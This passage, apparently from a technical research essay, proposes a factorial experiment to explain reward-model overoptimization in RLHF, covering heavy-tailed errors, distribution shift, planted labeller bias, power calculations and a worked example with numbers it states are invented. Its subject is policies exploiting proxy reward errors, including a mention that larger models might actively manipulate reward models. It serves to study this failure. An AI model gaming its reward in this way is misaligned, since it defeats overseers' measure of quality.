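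Other methods estimate the probabilities of even rarer events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model's most likely next token is a particular rare one, over a specified distribution of inputs. They compared two methods. One searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the search. The other fits a distribution to the model's output scores and extrapolates. The search method worked better, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using the model's internal activations.

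A reward model also computes its score from its final activations, so similar methods might estimate how often a proxy reward exceeds some high value. The same estimate is harder for the error, which also depends on the gold score, and both tasks concern a single token instead of a whole answer.

The option that takes the least compute is to extrapolate from the largest values in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for the probability that a query draws dangerous information out of a model. They transformed the probabilities $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$, fitted a straight line between the ten highest values and the logarithm of how rare they were, and extended the line. For misuse, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Because the fit uses only ten values, the results depend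 heavily on which queries are in the sample.

For reward errors, the analogous straight line of $\log\Pr(X>x)$ against $x$ assumes an exponential tail, which is what is in dispute. If the error is Pareto with $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-3}$, one answer in 100 has an error above 4.6, and one in 1,000 has an error above 10. Extending a straight line through these points predicts that one in a million has an error above 26, but the correct figure is 100. Assuming a power law when the tail is exponential overestimates extreme errors instead. If the tail is exponential with a rate of 1, one answer in 100 has an error above 4.6, and one in 1,000 has an error above 6.9. A power law through these points predicts that one in a million has an error above 23, but the correct figure is 14.

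Extrapolation can't establish which tail the error has, but it can show where the two forecasts differ enough to test. Researchers could make both forecasts from 1,000 answers and then draw 100,000 to check them. In the Pareto example, the forecasts are 21 and 46 for the size that one error in 100,000 exceeds, far enough apart that the larger sample would usually favour one of them.

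## How could one experiment test all three explanations together?

An experiment that changes one suspected cause at a time can give a result that depends on how the other causes are set. For example, new labels on the policy's own answers might stop the fall in gold reward if the labellers are accurate, but hardly help if they are biased. A factorial experiment deals with this by testing every combination of settings. The one described here is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

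### Precedents

The closest precedent concerns a different question, why online training on preferences usually beats offline training. Online training uses answers from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested five explanations, including that online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this one, the researchers saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On most of the datasets, the new policy did little better than with ordinary offline data, so the range of answers didn't explain the gap.

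That conclusion depended on the loss function. The first loss raised the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. When Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that trains the model to imitate the better answer, offline training on the shuffled answers roughly matched online training. If they had tested only one loss, they would have reached a clear conclusion that was wrong for the other.

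Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the same gap in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They used one optimizer for both kinds of training, to rule out optimizer differences as the cause, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. Choosing this way works only if the true explanation is among the candidates, so an experiment on overoptimization should be able to show that all three explanations are wrong.

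Crossing several factors has also been practical in language-model training. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes a factorial study of five training ingredients in small models, whose benefits mostly added up. The largest interaction between two ingredients was about 0.012 nats of loss, below the study's 0.02 threshold for practical importance even after allowing for differences between seeds. There is less reason to expect the causes of overoptimization to add up in this way, because biased labellers would pass their bias on to any new labels.

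### The eight cells

Each factor has one setting without the suspected cause and one with it. Crossing them gives $2\times2\times2=8$ cells.

| Factor | Without the suspected cause | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of the added error | Normal | Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, same variance |
| Answers behind the second batch of labels | Written by the optimized policy | Written by the base policy |
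| Planted bias | Labels follow the gold model | Labels also favour a feature that costs quality |

All eight cells would follow the same steps:

1. Train a first reward model on $N$ labelled pairs from the base policy, and optimize against it until the gold reward is near its peak.
2. Label another $N$ pairs, written by either the base policy or the optimized one. For best-of-n, the optimized policy's answers are the winners that the first reward model chose.
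3. Train a new reward model on all $2N$ pairs. Then go back to the base policy and optimize against the new model plus the added error, well past the peak.

Every cell therefore has the same number of labels and the benefit of a new reward model. Removing the bias means generating the labels without it, so the result doesn't depend on how well a debiasing method works.

The error has to be added to the finished reward model's score, because a preference label records only which answer won and can't convey an enormous error. New labels therefore can't repair the error either. The error should depend on a feature that the policy can learn and that is unrelated to the planted bias. The heavy-tailed and light-tailed versions should use the same feature, so that they differ only in shape. A standard deviation half that of the gold reward is a reasonable start, because an error of that relative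 size made best-of-n performance decline within a practical range of $n$ in Kwa and colleagues' simulation.

Researchers would run every cell with best-of-n and with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that preserves the size of extreme rewards. They would also need one control run outside the eight cells, trained directly on the gold reward.

### What to measure

Put the gold reward on a scale where the base policy's answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each run then has four outcomes:

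- **Peak:** the highest average gold reward at any checkpoint.
- **Fall:** the peak minus the gold reward at an endpoint that the researchers fixed in advance.
- **Final level:** the gold reward at the endpoint, which is negative if the policy has become worse than the base policy.
- **Gap:** the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in gold reward.

The fall in gold reward should be the main outcome, since it is what the three explanations are meant to account for. The gap between proxy and gold reward is the least useful of the four outcomes, because ordinary noise produces a gap even when the gold reward never falls.

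The peak gold reward is easy to overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose the gold reward has levelled off, and 20 checkpoints have independent sampling errors. With 128 test prompts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, the highest checkpoint would overstate the gold reward by about 0.17. With 2,000 prompts, it would overstate it by about 0.04. An apparent fall of that size after the peak would not be evidence of a real decline. To avoid this, researchers can use half the prompts to find the peak and the other half to measure the gold reward there.

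The experimenters should also choose the main outcome before the first run, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can choose which method wins. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison in which one training method had the best validation accuracy at step 40 and another had the highest training reward within 100 steps.

To help interpret the results, the experiment could also measure how often the reward model correctly ranks pairs of the policy's current answers. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy model's accuracy declined during online training, and they suggest that this partly explains the overoptimization they saw. But the answers in a pair may also become more alike during training, which makes them harder to rank even for a model that is accurate on unfamiliar text. Comparing accuracy on pairs with the same difference in gold reward would reduce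 this problem.

### Equal KL or equal proxy reward?

KL divergence grows much faster under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, partly because of changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The earlier length example (with $k=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$) shows how misleading this can be. Under exact reweighting, the true reward has fallen back to the base level at 8 nats. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run makes the same changes to length, but half its KL comes from irrelevant changes. At 8 nats, its true reward is 0.83 points above the base level, so reinforcement learning looks much safer. But at equal proxy reward, the two policies have the same true reward.

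When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and then reached a higher gold peak.

Proxy reward is a poor basis for comparing errors with different tails, though, because policies with equal proxy reward can have moved very different distances from the starting policy. With the glitch that adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, a policy that raises the share of glitched answers to 5% gains about 5 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the error were normal with the same variance, and the true reward had a variance of 1, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats.

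So KL is the better axis for comparing cells under one optimizer, and proxy reward is better for comparing the two optimizers within a cell. Reporting both would be sensible, with more trust placed in results that have the same sign on both axes. The KL estimates also have to be accurate enough for matching runs. Tang and colleagues estimated KL from one answer to each of 256 prompts, while Zhang and colleagues estimated their divergences on only 16 prompts.

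### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose reinforcement learning produces these falls in gold reward by 100 nats.

| Planted bias | Second batch of answers | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Optimized policy | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Removed | Base policy | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Present | Optimized policy | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Present | Base policy | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The main effect of a cause is the average fall in the four cells that have it, minus the average in the four that don't. For the planted bias,

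$$\frac{0.9+1.2+1.0+1.2}{4}-\frac{0.1+0.8+0.3+0.9}{4}=1.075-0.525=0.55.$$

In the same way, using only the base policy's answers adds 0.45 to the fall, and the heavy tail adds 0.10.

These averages hide the most interesting result. Average over the two tails, and look at what the base policy's answers add to the fall at each setting of the bias. Without the bias, they raise the fall from 0.20 to 0.85, a difference of 0.65. With the bias, they raise it from 0.95 to 1.20, a difference of only 0.25. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

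$$0.25-0.65=-0.40.$$

(Some studies, including *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, report half this number, which would be −0.20.) The other two-way interactions are both −0.10.

In this example, labelling the optimized policy's answers removes about three-quarters of the fall when the labels are accurate and about a fifth when they are biased. A team that tested relabelling only with biased labels would conclude that distribution shift hardly matters, while a team that used only accurate labels would conclude that it explains almost everything, and each would be right for the labels it used.

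The interaction could also be positive. Suppose the planted bias added 0.7 to the fall when all the labels were on the base policy's answers, but only 0.1 when half were on the optimized policy's. The labellers would be equally biased in both cases, so the likely explanation would be that the reward model extends their bias too far. Labellers who slightly favour long answers may still reject one that goes on for fifty paragraphs, but a reward model can't learn this without examples of such answers. Labelling some of them would limit the effect of the bias.

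An interaction can also arise because the fall has limits. It can't be less than zero, so once one repair has removed it, a second repair can't reduce it further. It also has an upper limit, because a policy that already writes repetitive nonsense can't get much worse. The upper limit could explain the −0.40 if 1.2 is about as far as the gold reward can fall. Researchers can check by computing the interaction at an earlier checkpoint, where every fall is smaller, and by repeating the calculation for the final level, which has no floor at zero.

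### How many seeds?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the fall between seeds in the same cell, and let $r$ be the number of seeds per cell. A main effect compares the average of $4r$ runs with the average of $4r$ others. An interaction compares four groups of $2r$ runs, so it is noisier. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the requirements are roughly

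$$r_{\text{main}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{2\Delta^2}\approx\frac{3.9\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},\qquad r_{\text{interaction}}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The table assumes $\sigma=0.3$, which is a guess that a pilot study would have to check.

| Effect on the fall | Seeds per cell, main effect | Seeds per cell, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 142 |

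Nine seeds per cell, or 72 reinforcement-learning runs, would be enough to detect the interaction in the example, but not to determine whether the tail matters. The estimated tail effect of 0.10 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.24, which includes both zero and effects large enough to matter. To conclude that the tail is unimportant, researchers would have to specify beforehand the largest effect they consider negligible, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

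The factorial design needs fewer runs to detect main effects than three separate two-arm experiments, because every run counts in all three comparisons. It can detect main effects of 0.4 with 24 runs, while the separate experiments would need 54 in total for the same power and would not reveal interactions. Verma gives the two-arm formula and applies it to accuracy scores that vary by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

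Verma also stresses that $\sigma$ must be the variation between independent runs, not between checkpoints of one run or between samples of test questions. In this experiment, each independent run needs a new reward model trained on newly sampled pairs, because even a reward model's seed can determine whether overoptimization occurs. Nine policies trained against one reward model would all be affected by the same chance errors in that model, so the results would look far more certain than they are.

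When each group has only a few runs, differences caused by the random seed can look like a real effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups ($p=0.0016$).

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that the error rates of such tests can be wrong when the data violate the tests' assumptions. That is a real risk here because some runs in a cell may collapse while others don't, which would make the falls far from normally distributed. A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It shuffles the cell labels many times to see how often chance alone gives an effect as large as the one observed.

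The experiment would also involve 56 tests, because three main effects and four interactions would each be tested on four outcomes and with two optimizers. If nothing had any effect, about three of these tests would still look significant. The researchers should choose in advance the few tests that matter most and treat the rest as exploratory.

Reducing $\sigma$ may take less compute than adding runs. One way to reduce it is to use the same prompts, starting weights and data order in all eight cells for each seed. If the results of cells that share a seed then have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs five seeds instead of nine. Verma reports a larger reduction from a training setup with about a third of the usual variation between seeds, which lowered the number of seeds needed in one case from 56 to six or seven.

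With small models, the experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for each seed of their four-round experiment, and about 18 more to score the results with the gold model. At that rate, 72 four-round runs would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, and this design should take less because each run needs at most two rounds.

### From results to conclusions

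The patterns in the table can occur together, since a fall can have more than one cause. The last five rows fit none of the three explanations.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The heavy tail adds a large fall under both optimizers | An error of this size and shape can cause overoptimization by itself |
| The heavy tail adds a fall under best-of-n only | Reinforcement learning doesn't exploit this error, so this tail can't explain falls there |
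| Labels on the optimized policy's answers remove most of the fall, with or without the planted bias | Distribution shift, or mistakes that only optimized answers reveal |
| The planted bias adds the same fall with either source of answers | Relabelling doesn't repair the damage from biased labels |
| Labels on the optimized policy's answers help only without the planted bias | Distribution shift causes a fall, but only accurate labels repair it |
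| The planted bias does harm only when all labels are on the base policy's answers | The reward model extends the bias further than the labellers would |
| All cells fall equally, but the run on gold reward keeps improving | An error that none of the factors changes, such as a reward model too simple to learn from the new labels |
| The run on gold reward also falls | The training procedure damages the policy |
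| Proxy and gold reward fall together | A training failure, not overoptimization |
| Gold reward falls, but people prefer the later answers | A mistake in the gold model |
| No cell falls | Too little optimization to test anything |

The best-of-n runs allow one more check, because independent error alone can't take their final level below zero. This check is most useful in the cell with heavy-tailed error and no other suspected cause, where the level should return to zero and stay there.

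If gold reward falls under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n at the same proxy reward, then probably either the policy has begun to write kinds of answers that the base policy almost never produces, or training has become unstable. The run trained on gold reward helps separate these two causes.

### Would the answer hold for natural errors and larger models?

The heavy-tail and bias factors change only the errors that the researchers added, so only the source of the answers affects the reward model's natural errors. The experiment could therefore show that distribution shift makes true reward fall without any added errors, but for heavy tails and bias it could show only how much harm a known amount of added error does. Those amounts should come from measurements of a real reward model, such as the tail of its errors on the base policy's answers and the credit it gives to a feature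 in counterfactual pairs. If the natural tail is light, as Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward scores suggest, the heavy-tailed conditions describe something that could happen but probably doesn't.

Scaling down the result from a large dose isn't a safe way to predict the effect of a smaller one. As in the earlier model with one harmful feature, halving the dose can move the gold peak past the end of the run, so no fall appears. A planted bias is also simpler than most natural ones because it concerns a single feature that somebody chose.

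The evidence on policy size is mildly encouraging, since size made little difference in either Gao and colleagues' experiments or Tang and colleagues' experiments. In the latter, policies of 770 million and 3 billion parameters peaked at similar KL divergences, though the comparison is loose because the two sizes started from different base policies. Today's leading models are much larger than any of these, and nobody has published the same comparison for them.

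A similar peak could come from a different mix of causes. Tang and colleagues repeated their shuffled-data test with policies of up to 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks, offline training on shuffled answers came closer to online training as the policies grew. The range of answers explained little of the gap between offline and online training for small policies, but more of it for large ones. The relative importance of the causes of overoptimization could also change with policy size.

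Reward-model size also affects how well remedies work. When Wolf and colleagues increased their reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, results improved most for methods that combined several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. A remedy's performance in a small experiment may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in a large one.

More capable policies may also find exploits that small ones miss. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and warned that their trends might no longer hold once models can. A planted feature that a small policy never discovers would look harmless in this experiment, but a larger policy might adopt it within a few steps.

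The best check is to repeat part of the experiment with a larger policy and reward model, after writing down predictions based on the small-scale results. The larger experiment should keep at least the heavy-tailed cell with no other suspected cause, along with the four cells that measure the interaction between bias and data source. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* gives a reason to keep a heavy-tailed cell even if the tail made no difference at the small scale. One of its ingredients had an average effect near zero, but the study never ran the full recipe without it, so its results couldn't show whether removing it would help.
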